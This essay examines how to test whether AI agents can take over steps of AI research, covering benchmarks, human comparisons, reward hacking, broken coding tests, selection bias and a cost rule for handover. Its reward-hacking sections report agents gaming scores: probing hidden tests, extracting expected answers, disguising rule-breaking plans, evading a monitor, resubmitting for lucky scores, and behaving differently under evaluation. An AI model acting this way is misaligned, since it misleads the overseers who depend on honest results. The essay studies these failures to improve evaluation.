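The evaluator used three to five benchmarks per failure. It combined the share of the gap closed on each benchmark using a geometric mean, which multiplies the n shares together and takes the nth root. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third would score 43%, compared with 63% under an ordinary average. A method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. The geometric mean made it hard for an agent to succeed by doing well on only some benchmarks.

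An experiment with a single benchmark shows why that mattered. *Good Ideas Are Already Abundant*, a commentary on the study, reports from the study's appendix that agents optimising for one prompt-injection benchmark closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap. The negative figure means that the trained model did worse than the untrained one on that benchmark.

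For the main runs, Chen and colleagues kept a further benchmark for each failure where the agents could not read it. The leading method beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten failures. They then used the same benchmark to choose among the leading methods and tried the chosen ones on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, where the gains persisted. The chosen methods also did better on almost every failure in Petri, a tool in which one model invents difficult conversations and another scores the target model's worst behaviour. The Petri results are stronger evidence than the benchmark results because nobody had used Petri to select a method. But all of these checks only compare a method with no treatment, which is a weak test for a company that already has a working training procedure.

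The agents' methods also lowered the model's instruction-following scores in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered scores in general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following, but their samples were so small that a drop had to reach roughly 11 to 13 points to count as clear. Somebody would still have to decide whether less deception was worth the lower instruction-following scores, because the scoring rule didn't weigh one against the other.

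### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had written about at least one of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. The margin depends greatly on whether the comparison is with the average human idea or the best one. On deception, according to Anthropic, the human ideas closed 20% of the gap on average, while the agents' best methods closed an average of 85% across several runs. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

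Anthropic does not treat this as a direct contest because the agents could revise their ideas after seeing a score and the researchers could not. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so they probably also benefited from luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, but a single benchmark without improvement was enough for a zero, and a researcher who had seen the result might have fixed the problem in an afternoon. Chen and colleagues also note that researchers at leading AI companies might have had stronger incentives and more time to develop good ideas.

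The researchers' ideas also served as starting points for the agents. In 30 runs, the agents had to implement one human idea faithfully before they could change or abandon it. In another 30, they chose their own direction. The final scores were similar. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either, although varied starting directions had made a large difference in April.

One possible explanation for the contrast is that the August agents had already read a literature review. In a test on sycophancy, agents closed 29.4% of the gap with the review and 20.7% without it, based on a single run of each. Both groups had the review, which consists largely of human ideas, so the experiment tested whether it helps for a person to pick the first idea. Chen and colleagues say it did not test whether human ideas help. The agents also stayed close to what they had read. On sycophancy,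 98% of their methods used one published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

A last experiment came closer to a real handover. Claude Sonnet 5, a somewhat weaker model than Claude Opus 4.8, had to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. It could create training data but not change the training method. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit covering all ten failures, using about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. This result is far better than what the April trial achieved on a large model, but Sonnet 5 was trying to improve results on that same audit, and Anthropic's full training has to address many problems outside the ten.

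### Choosing the next step

An agent with a leaderboard can make up for poor judgement by trying many things. Anthropic has tested judgement more directly, using records of its researchers' sessions with Claude between January and March 2026. The researchers were working on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. In each session, Anthropic identified a moment when the researcher led the work off course for a while. It showed various models only what had happened before that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step.

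Across 129 such moments, Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview 64% of the time. With so few moments, chance could move the second figure by about eight percentage points in either direction, but the increase still suggests that the later model was better at this task.

Anthropic picked these moments because the researcher had chosen badly, so a model could often do better simply by proposing something else. The figures therefore do not mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. As a check on the judge, Anthropic repeated the test with 127 moments at which the researcher's next move had been strong. In that test, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

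A model's overall win rate depends heavily on which moments are selected. If it wins 64% of the time after a bad human choice and 20% of the time after a good one, about two thirds of the choices would have to be bad for it to win half the time overall. Skilled researchers presumably go wrong less often than that. The estimate is rough, because real sessions also contain many moments between these extremes and the 20% figure is for several models together.

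Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, either, so the judge knew how the researcher's choice had turned out but had to guess how the model's would have. The test is therefore more useful for comparing models with each other than for deciding whether to let one choose the next experiment. It might support a more limited handover, in which the model comments on a researcher's plan and the researcher decides. Even then, a developer would want to know how often the model objects to good plans, which the test does not measure because the model always has to propose a next step.

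### Questions without a fixed score

Much research has no score to optimise, and part of the work is deciding what evidence would answer the question. One way to test AI on such research is to submit papers it has written to a conference without telling the reviewers which ones they are. A system called AI Scientist-v2 had three papers reviewed for a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But reviewers disagree a great deal. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two committees, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only those that succeed.

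Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, therefore tried another method, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question from a finished but unpublished paper and asked one or more of the paper's authors to grade the result as a conference submission. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

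They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One examined the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other sought a way to detect when the data given to a model for spreadsheet-like tables no longer resemble its training data. For each paper, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional GPU credits and open web access.

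The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty GPU set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed a bug in the agents' software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but did not help with the experiments. Nine of eleven contributors to the study had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

The graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents went wrong in following them up. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours to explore different approaches but settled on one after five hours. The other agent considered six approaches and discarded them all within fourteen hours, after tests on small or artificial data that could not show whether the approaches worked.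 It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original study, called this reasoning "a huge leap".

The agents fell short despite receiving criticism. Each could ask a second copy of the model to review its drafts. These reviews never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

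In the two Anthropic projects, failed ideas got low scores and better ideas got higher ones. In this study, the agents instead received long reviews that mixed fatal objections with trivial ones, and they treated both kinds much the same. If models could judge research reliably, developers might be able to turn open-ended questions into something closer to a scored task. This study does not show whether models can judge research reliably, because a reviewer that rejects everything would also have rejected these two papers.

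Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to come soon, and that this could have influenced their design and interpretation. The agents could not report failure without writing a paper, which may have pushed one of them towards its weak negative result. The original researchers had months, but the agents did not use their full budgets, so more time probably would not have changed much.

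The choice of software is a less likely explanation. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. This agent found a more realistic data set but again ran experiments too small to support its conclusions. It also spent its whole budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. The researchers could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and newer models may do better. But TechRadar reported that agents at OpenAI still had difficulty with research judgement and planning experiments in the autumn of 2026.

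### Which parts of research the tests cover

The table shows who was responsible for each part of the work. A dash means that the test did not involve that part.

| Part of research | Weak-to-strong project | Ten failures | 129 moments | Unpublished questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | People | People | People | People |
| Deciding what counts as success | People | People | People | Agent, within conference standards |
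| Forming hypotheses | Agent, from an assigned direction | Agent, usually unaided | – | Agent |
| Designing and running experiments | Agent | Agent | Model proposes one step | Agent |
| Interpreting results | Agent, guided by the score | Agent, guided by the score | Model, for one decision | Agent |
| Abandoning a poor approach | Agent, guided by the score | Agent, guided by the score | Model, for one decision | Agent |

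No test covers the first row, and none requires a model to divide computing power among competing projects or decide whether a promising result on a small model should be used in an expensive training run. These decisions are hard to test because it may take months to see whether they were good, and a company rarely finds out what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

Opinions differ on how much this omission matters. Anthropic concedes that choosing problems may be the most important part of research. But it argues that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. On this view, agents that can pursue a fixed goal could greatly speed up AI development even if people always set the goals. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge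 not knowing how much of the work at leading AI companies depends on open-ended research.

The results point to a weakness in the argument, because the agents' worst mistakes had little to do with a lack of great ideas. One such mistake, dropping a hypothesis after a test too small to settle it, would also spoil routine, incremental work wherever no reliable score exposed it.

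## When a good test score misleads

A score can expose a bad idea only if it measures the intended work correctly. Suppose an agent reports that its version of the sparse-attention model costs 3% less to train. The agent may have exploited the scoring program, the test may be faulty, or the gain may be luck or disappear in a larger model. A developer who compares the score with a pass mark before checking for these problems could hand a step to AI because of a gain that doesn't exist.

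### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means exploiting the scoring rule to raise the score without doing the intended task. This is possible because most tests measure something that usually accompanies good work, such as passing checks, rather than the work itself. In the training-code example, an agent might find the file of expected outputs and write a program that copies them. The program would pass every correctness check and run extremely fast.

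METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a model completes at a given success rate, in this case 50%. METR estimates it by giving the model software tasks of very different lengths and marking each attempt as a success or a failure.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate for the model depended heavily on how it counted such attempts.

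| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | – |

The estimates range from less than two working days to almost seven 40-hour weeks, and METR considers none of them a robust measurement. If cheating counts as failure, the estimate may be too low, because the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. If it counts as success, the model gets credit for work it didn't do, and the resulting estimate of 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a model at this level. All three estimates also depend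 on METR having detected the cheating, and METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

METR relied instead on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, which suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, and METR did not believe it could fully automate AI research. For a handover decision, the 11.3-hour figure is probably the most useful of the three, because a company gains nothing from a task that the model only appears to have done. The figure is less reassuring for a safety assessment, because cheating may hide how much the model could do honestly.

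The usual remedy is to isolate the evaluator, as AI4AI-Bench does, and then check the record of the agent's work for cheating. In Anthropic's project on ten alignment failures, Chen and colleagues had a model scan all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39. In ten of these, the agent built training data that copied the format of a benchmark while trying to get past the monitor. In eight, it disguised a plan that broke the rules. No attempt of either kind reached the top three on a leaderboard. The true number of cheating attempts may be higher, because this method works best when agents describe their intentions openly.

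Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so good behaviour in an evaluation is weaker evidence of good behaviour in ordinary work than it seems. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the evaluation environment.

### Faulty and leaked tests

An honest agent can still get the wrong score if the test is faulty. SWE-bench Verified, long a standard test of coding ability, contains 500 problems from open-source software projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code as it was before people fixed it. It writes a change without seeing the tests, and passes only if all of them succeed. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and selecting 500 of them.

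OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, which an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a detail that the description did not. For example, the tests for one problem required a function named `get_annotation`, so they rejected correct solutions that used another name. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. Another 5.1% had other serious faults.

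The 59.4% is a share of the audited problems only. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set, though the rest may also contain faults. If nobody could solve those 82 problems from the description alone, an honest model could score at most 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which would have left little room to measure further progress.

Some models did have more information than the description provided. The problems and their solutions are public, and AI companies train on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included information about the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some problems, all three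 could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the description word for word. This made the faulty tests more misleading, because a model that had memorized the official solution could pass where a model with a different but equally good solution would fail.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer test with 731 public tasks. The best pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this test too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of all tasks. A separate review, with five engineers per task, found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

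Faults of this kind can also raise scores. For 9.4% of tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 tasks were sound. A model with a pass rate of 80.3% passed 587, so at least 56 of its passes were on broken tasks.

Others had also found problems. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong about an independent audit, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test. The company had found that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

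OpenAI now favours tests that experienced developers write from scratch. A company that tests a model on its own training code can worry less about public leaks, although its models may have trained on that code. The company still has to check that the tests accept different correct solutions and reject incomplete ones.

### Picking the best of many noisy results

Luck can inflate the best score in a long search, such as Karpathy's 700 experiments, even when the test is sound. Scores vary partly by chance because training usually starts from random values and a test has a limited number of questions.

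Suppose an agent tests 100 variants of a model, all with a true accuracy of 70%. If the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the best of the 100 scores will be about 72.5% on average. The agent would report a gain of 2.5 points even though none of its changes made any difference.

The size of this error depends on the noise and the number of variants:

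| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best score, with noise of 1 point |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The developer can remove this error by training the winning variant again from a new random start and measuring it on new questions. The luck that made it the winner does not carry over, so its expected score is 70%. The new score still has noise of 1 point, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. This only works if the new test plays no part in choosing the winner. If the agent ran ten variants on it and kept the best, the reported score would again be about 1.5 points too high on average.

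In a real search, some variants are probably better than others. Suppose the true accuracies also vary, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 100 variants will then score about 3.5 points above the average, and about half of that lead will remain on a fresh test. A developer should therefore expect a real gain to shrink on a second test, and should compare the second result with the pass mark.

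The error is often smaller than in these examples, because all the variants are usually tested on the same questions, so much of the noise affects them equally. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured the error in automated searches on 58 classification datasets. It compared the best test score among the candidates with the test score of the candidate that a separate validation set would have picked. The average difference was 0.11 percentage points with two candidates, 0.13 with ten and 0.27 with 80.

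The problem can be much worse when an agent revises its method after every score. In an experiment in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to predict a model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent had results from six models and learned its prediction error after each attempt. Over 34 candidate methods, the error on those six models fell from 2.43 to 0.01 percentage points. On a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00. The agent had fitted its method so closely to the six models that its predictions for the seventh did not improve.

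Some agents deliberately exploit noise in test scores. In 26 of the 39 cheating cases that Chen and colleagues confirmed, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One of these resubmissions reached the top three on its leaderboard. Automated research systems can introduce the same error when they write up results. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) found evidence that such systems choose which experiment to report by its test score, so the score is no longer a fresh test.

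Letting agents calculate their own scores adds another source of noise. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested a research agent from Meta on 30 past machine-learning competitions. In one version, the agent chose its own validation data and reported its own results. On average, it would have beaten 56.8% of human competitors after 24 hours and 56.3% after 72. In the other version, an outside program scored every solution on the same hidden data and used a separate hidden set to pick the final one. With this setup, the agent would have beaten an average of 71.8% after 24 hours and 76.0% after 72.

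Using a separate set of data for the final choice made very little difference. Hambardzumyan and colleagues therefore attribute most of the earlier failure to inconsistent scoring, including lucky data splits and bugs that produced perfect scores, rather than to agents memorising the data. They do not rule out memorisation becoming a problem when agents have more computing power.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) also found in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* that reusing a test does less harm than one might expect. They let agents search for better models on eight datasets, then had a language model compress each winning strategy into a note of at most 32 or 64 tokens. A fresh agent received only the note and the training data, and largely matched the original performance. The notes were too short to hold thousands of accidental details about a particular test, but they could hold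 a useful strategy, which often consists of a few familiar choices, such as a model size and a batch size.

This suggests checking a score by having a fresh agent work from the short note. Bertran and colleagues gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. Of 102 saved models, 38 scored over 10% better on that data than on held-out data, and these advantages disappeared when a fresh agent worked from the note. The check caught all 38 and wrongly flagged about 9% of the honest results. Another option is to limit feedback. Agents that learned only whether each attempt had beaten the previous best did at least as well as agents that saw exact scores.

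### Gains that shrink in larger models

AI companies test most ideas on small models because they can't afford a full-sized training run for each one. But a change may fix a problem that only small models have, or its settings may be wrong for a larger model. Results from small models can also mislead because, as *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) points out, these models are unusually difficult to tune.

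Research on optimizers, the rules that adjust a model's parameters during training, provides a well-documented case. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models, but researchers have claimed that several newer ones are 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared ten of these with AdamW on models of about 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned every optimizer carefully and measured how much text each needed to reach the same prediction error. The best alternatives were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast on the largest.

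Many of the larger claims came from comparisons with a badly tuned version of AdamW. Changing only the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, made one widely used AdamW recipe up to twice as fast on a small model. An agent can produce the same false gain by tuning its own variant but not the starting code. Wen, Hall and colleagues also found that the ranking of two optimizers could reverse late in training, so an agent that judges ideas by short runs may discard the better one.

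Researchers disagree about whether the advantage has to shrink. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) cites a study in which Muon, one of the newer optimizers, stayed about twice as fast as AdamW from 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The paper argues that the gains persist if researchers adjust the settings correctly as the model grows. A gain that vanishes may therefore reflect poor settings rather than a bad idea. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's unsuccessful trial of a weak-to-strong method on Claude Sonnet 4.

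Agents may not notice when their earlier findings stop applying. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that first worked on an image classifier with 5.8 million parameters. It found that removing mixup, a technique that blends training images together, raised accuracy by 0.68 percentage points. When the agent moved to a classifier with 22 million parameters, it kept its old settings and rechecked them only after a person prompted it. On this classifier, using mixup raised accuracy by 0.77 points. The second task also had 100 image categories instead of ten, which may explain the reversal better than model size does. The paper recommends recording the conditions under which each finding held and retesting the most important findings whenever those conditions change.

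Small experiments are still useful for drawing up a shortlist. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested seven methods of selecting training data, taken from a search on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on a model with 7 billion. The top two methods on the smaller model were also the top two on the larger one, though they swapped places and were almost tied, while the third fell to fifth.

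Ideas from short runs can also work in longer ones. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) collected ideas from searches in which each model trained for ten minutes. They gave these ideas to a new search, then trained the resulting model for an hour. It reached 0.9112 bits per byte on held-out text, compared with 0.9295 for a reference model of almost the same size. The new search could combine and alter the ideas, so the result does not show how many would have worked individually.

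Developers usually retest a change on increasingly large models. The sparse-attention team might try 200 variants on a model with 100 million parameters, the best ten at 300 million and the best three at one billion, also tuning the original model at each size. If the winner reduces training costs by 10%, then 6%, then 3% as the models grow, it may save nothing in the company's main model. A steady saving of 5% would be more promising.

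### A sequence of checks

A developer can put these remedies in order so that the most expensive checks apply only to the few changes that pass the others.

1. Before the search, the developer puts the evaluator and its data where the agent cannot read or edit them.
2. After the search, the developer scores the winner on held-out tests. New questions from the same benchmark will expose luck, but a different benchmark is needed to expose a method that works only on the first one.
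3. The developer then trains both the old and the new version several times from different random starts. If each result has noise *s*, the difference between two averages of *n* runs has noise *s* × √(2/*n*). With noise of 1 point, a gain of half a point needs 32 runs of each version before it is twice as large as the noise.
4. The next test uses a larger model, with settings adjusted for its size. If the gain shrinks, the developer can try one or two further sizes before deciding whether to use the change in an expensive training run.
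5. Finally, a person reads the winning change and tries to explain why it works. A reader may notice that the code skips part of the task, or that the gain comes from a setting nobody had tuned in the original. This takes skilled people's time, so it makes sense to reserve it for changes that have passed the other checks.

If a change fails one of the later checks, the developer should be careful about what to tell the agent. An agent that learns its score on the held-out tests and tries again has started to optimise for those tests, so the next candidate will need new ones.

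## How high the pass mark should be

A gain that survives all of these checks is real, but the developer still has to decide whether the model produces such gains often enough to take over the step. Matching human performance is neither necessary nor sufficient for handover, although it is the obvious pass mark. By that standard, if a skilled engineer reaches a fourfold speedup in a working day, a model that does the same would seem ready.

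A model doesn't need to match people's failure rate to be useful. It can fail more often and still save time, provided its attempts use few resources and somebody can quickly spot the bad ones. For example, a model that repairs crashed training runs only half the time is useful if anyone can see whether a run has started again. Matching people's failure rate isn't sufficient either, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose an engineer and a model each get one change in ten wrong. If the engineer's mistakes crash the program while the model's corrupt the results without anyone noticing, the model's mistakes will do far more damage.

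The pass mark should depend on the model's reliability, the effort needed to check its work, the chance that a check catches an error, and the harm a missed error would do.

### Reliability along a chain

Many steps in AI development use the output of earlier ones. If a project needs *n* steps to succeed, each succeeds with probability *p*, and failures are independent, the whole project succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. A model that succeeds 95% of the time at each of 20 steps would therefore complete only about 36% of projects. At 99% per step, it would complete about 82%, and completing 95% would require about 99.7% per step.

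Checks between steps help a great deal. If a reviewer catches 90% of the errors and somebody corrects them before the next step begins, the reliability of each step rises from 95% to 99.5%. A 20-step project then succeeds about 90% of the time instead of 36%.

Real failures are often not independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An average of 95% could hide one kind of step that the model always gets wrong. Any project that included this step would fail, however many times the agent retried. The developer should find the step and have a human do it, since a model could meet a higher average pass mark and still fail at that step.

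### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

A model that must succeed more reliably can take on only shorter tasks, and METR's time horizons show how much shorter. METR reads the 50% and 80% horizons off the same curve, which predicts a model's chance of success from how long a task takes people.

Anthropic cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview reached a 50% horizon of "at least" 16 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives about four hours for the same model on METR's 80% chart. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore cuts the task length to a quarter or less. The gap was similar for GPT-5 in August 2025, when forum user tdko reported METR's figures as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

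Such a comparison only works if both figures come from the same set of tasks. When METR (2026) changed its tasks in January, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, although the models had not changed.

The Mythos Preview figures also allow a rough estimate for stricter standards. On a curve like METR's, horizons of 16 hours at 50% and four hours at 80% mean the odds of success equal 16 hours divided by the task's length. A 95% success rate requires odds of 19 to 1, which gives a horizon of about 50 minutes. For 99%, the horizon would be about ten minutes. Since 16 hours is a lower bound, the true curve may be flatter, which would make these horizons shorter.

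METR does not publish a 99% horizon. To measure one, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The curve may also have the wrong shape for short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. A small error in the measured success rate can therefore greatly change a horizon in this range, which includes GPT-5's 80% horizon.

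The horizons also suggest that the formula for chains underestimates the chance that one agent will complete one long task. If a 16-hour task consisted of four independent four-hour pieces, each with an 80% chance of success, the agent would complete all four only 41% of the time. METR's result implies a success rate of at least 50%. The gap may arise because agents repair some earlier mistakes, or because their failures are concentrated in certain tasks.

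According to METR, the 80% horizon has grown at about the same rate as the 50% horizon, and Anthropic estimates that this rate is a doubling roughly every four months. A fourfold gap is two doublings, so a developer who insists on 80% would wait about eight months longer than one who accepts 50%. This fits the two models above. On METR's newer tasks, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about three and a half hours, and Mythos Preview's 80% horizon passed that about eight months later.

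METR's time horizons are too uncertain to serve as exact pass marks. In a March analysis, METR (2026) noted that its roughly 230 tasks have to cover a range from one second to more than 20 hours. The human completion times are also uncertain, because METR averages only successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

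A company's own engineers would also finish many tasks faster than METR's contractors, who start with little background. Real work is messier too, and Naam estimates the 80% horizon on research tasks at only about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and about nine minutes inside Google. A developer therefore needs to measure reliability on its own version of the step.

### A break-even rule

The rule below is an illustration, not any company's policy. It favours handover if

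AI cost + checking cost + (1 − *p*) × [*d* × redo cost + (1 − *d*) × harm] < human cost

Here *p* is the model's success rate and *d* is the share of its errors that the check catches. The redo cost applies to caught errors, and the harm applies to missed ones. Checking means examining the finished work, not monitoring the agent's actions along the way.

Suppose an engineer needs six hours to speed up a piece of training code. Using the model costs the equivalent of half an hour, and checking its code takes one hour. The model succeeds 70% of the time, and the check catches 90% of its errors. When it does, the engineer does the job after all, which takes six hours. A missed error spoils a small experiment and costs 40 hours. The expected cost of handing over the step is

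0.5 + 1 + 0.3 × (0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 40) = 4.3 hours

This is less than six hours, so the developer should hand over the step even though the model fails three times in ten. If other teams build on the spoiled results before anyone notices, and the harm rises to 200 hours, the expected time is 9.1 hours and the engineer should keep the job. The expected times of the two options are equal when the harm is 96 hours.

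The developer can also keep the other figures in the table fixed and solve the rule for *p* to find the lowest success rate at which handover is worthwhile.

| Harm of a missed error | Pass mark with a one-hour check that catches 90% | Pass mark with no check |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 52% | 86% |
| 200 hours | 82% | 97% |

For the same task, the pass mark ranges from just above 50% to nearly 100%. These numbers don't depend on how often the engineer succeeds, because the example assumes that the engineer never makes a mistake and that nobody reviews their work.

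Suppose, more realistically, that the engineer succeeds 90% of the time and the work goes through the same check. If a missed error wastes 200 hours, the human route takes an average of 6 + 1 + 0.1 × (0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 200) = 9.5 hours. Handing over the step now takes slightly less time, at 9.1 hours, even though the model fails three times as often. But if the model also succeeded 90% of the time and made subtler errors, of which the reviewer caught only half, handing over the step would take 11.8 hours, longer than the human route.

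Because the rule uses averages, it suits steps that a company repeats many times and whose failures it can tolerate. It works poorly for a rare failure that could ruin a very expensive training run, and it leaves out harm to people outside the company unless somebody assigns that harm a number.

### Evidence from code review

A developer can measure the AI cost and the human cost fairly easily, but the cost and quality of checking are harder to measure, partly because they change as the model produces more work. A team with 40 hours a week for review can check 40 changes at an hour each, however many the model writes. Any further changes have to wait, receive less attention or go in without human review. Anthropic faces this choice because human review has already become a bottleneck there.

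He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of using AI to help double the number of code changes merged per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, about 90% of the changes carried the company's label for AI-written code.

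| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share of changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of changes grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had to handle about twice as many. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month and approved roughly twice as many others without comment. The share of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. With the growth in total changes, the number that no person reviewed must have risen about ninefold.

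Despite this, developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before. In the days after an AI-written change was merged, its author was also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they caution that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The company may also have used AI mainly for safer changes. The missing reviews might have caught few serious errors, or the errors they would have caught may not have appeared yet.

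Other data are slightly less favourable. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures on more than 10,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering work. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes, but review time rose by 91% and the number of bugs by 9%.

Under the break-even rule, a hurried review could lose more time than it saves. Suppose that in the example with a harm of 40 hours, a busy reviewer spends 15 minutes instead of an hour and catches half of the errors instead of 90%. The reviewer saves 45 minutes, but the total expected time rises from 4.3 to 7.7 hours, and handing over the step is no longer worthwhile.

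Anthropic estimates, based on the bugs behind past incidents, that its automated reviewer catches about a third of errors. This is one of the few published figures on how many errors a check catches. These bugs had already got past whatever checks were in place, so the figure measures what a second check adds, and the reviewer might catch a larger share of ordinary errors. If it caught a third of the errors that the human reviewer in the example missed, the combined check would catch 93%. With a harm of 200 hours, the expected total time would fall from 9.1 to 7.2 hours, a substantial improvement but still more than the engineer's six. Anthropic gives no rate of false alarms, which would add to the time spent checking.

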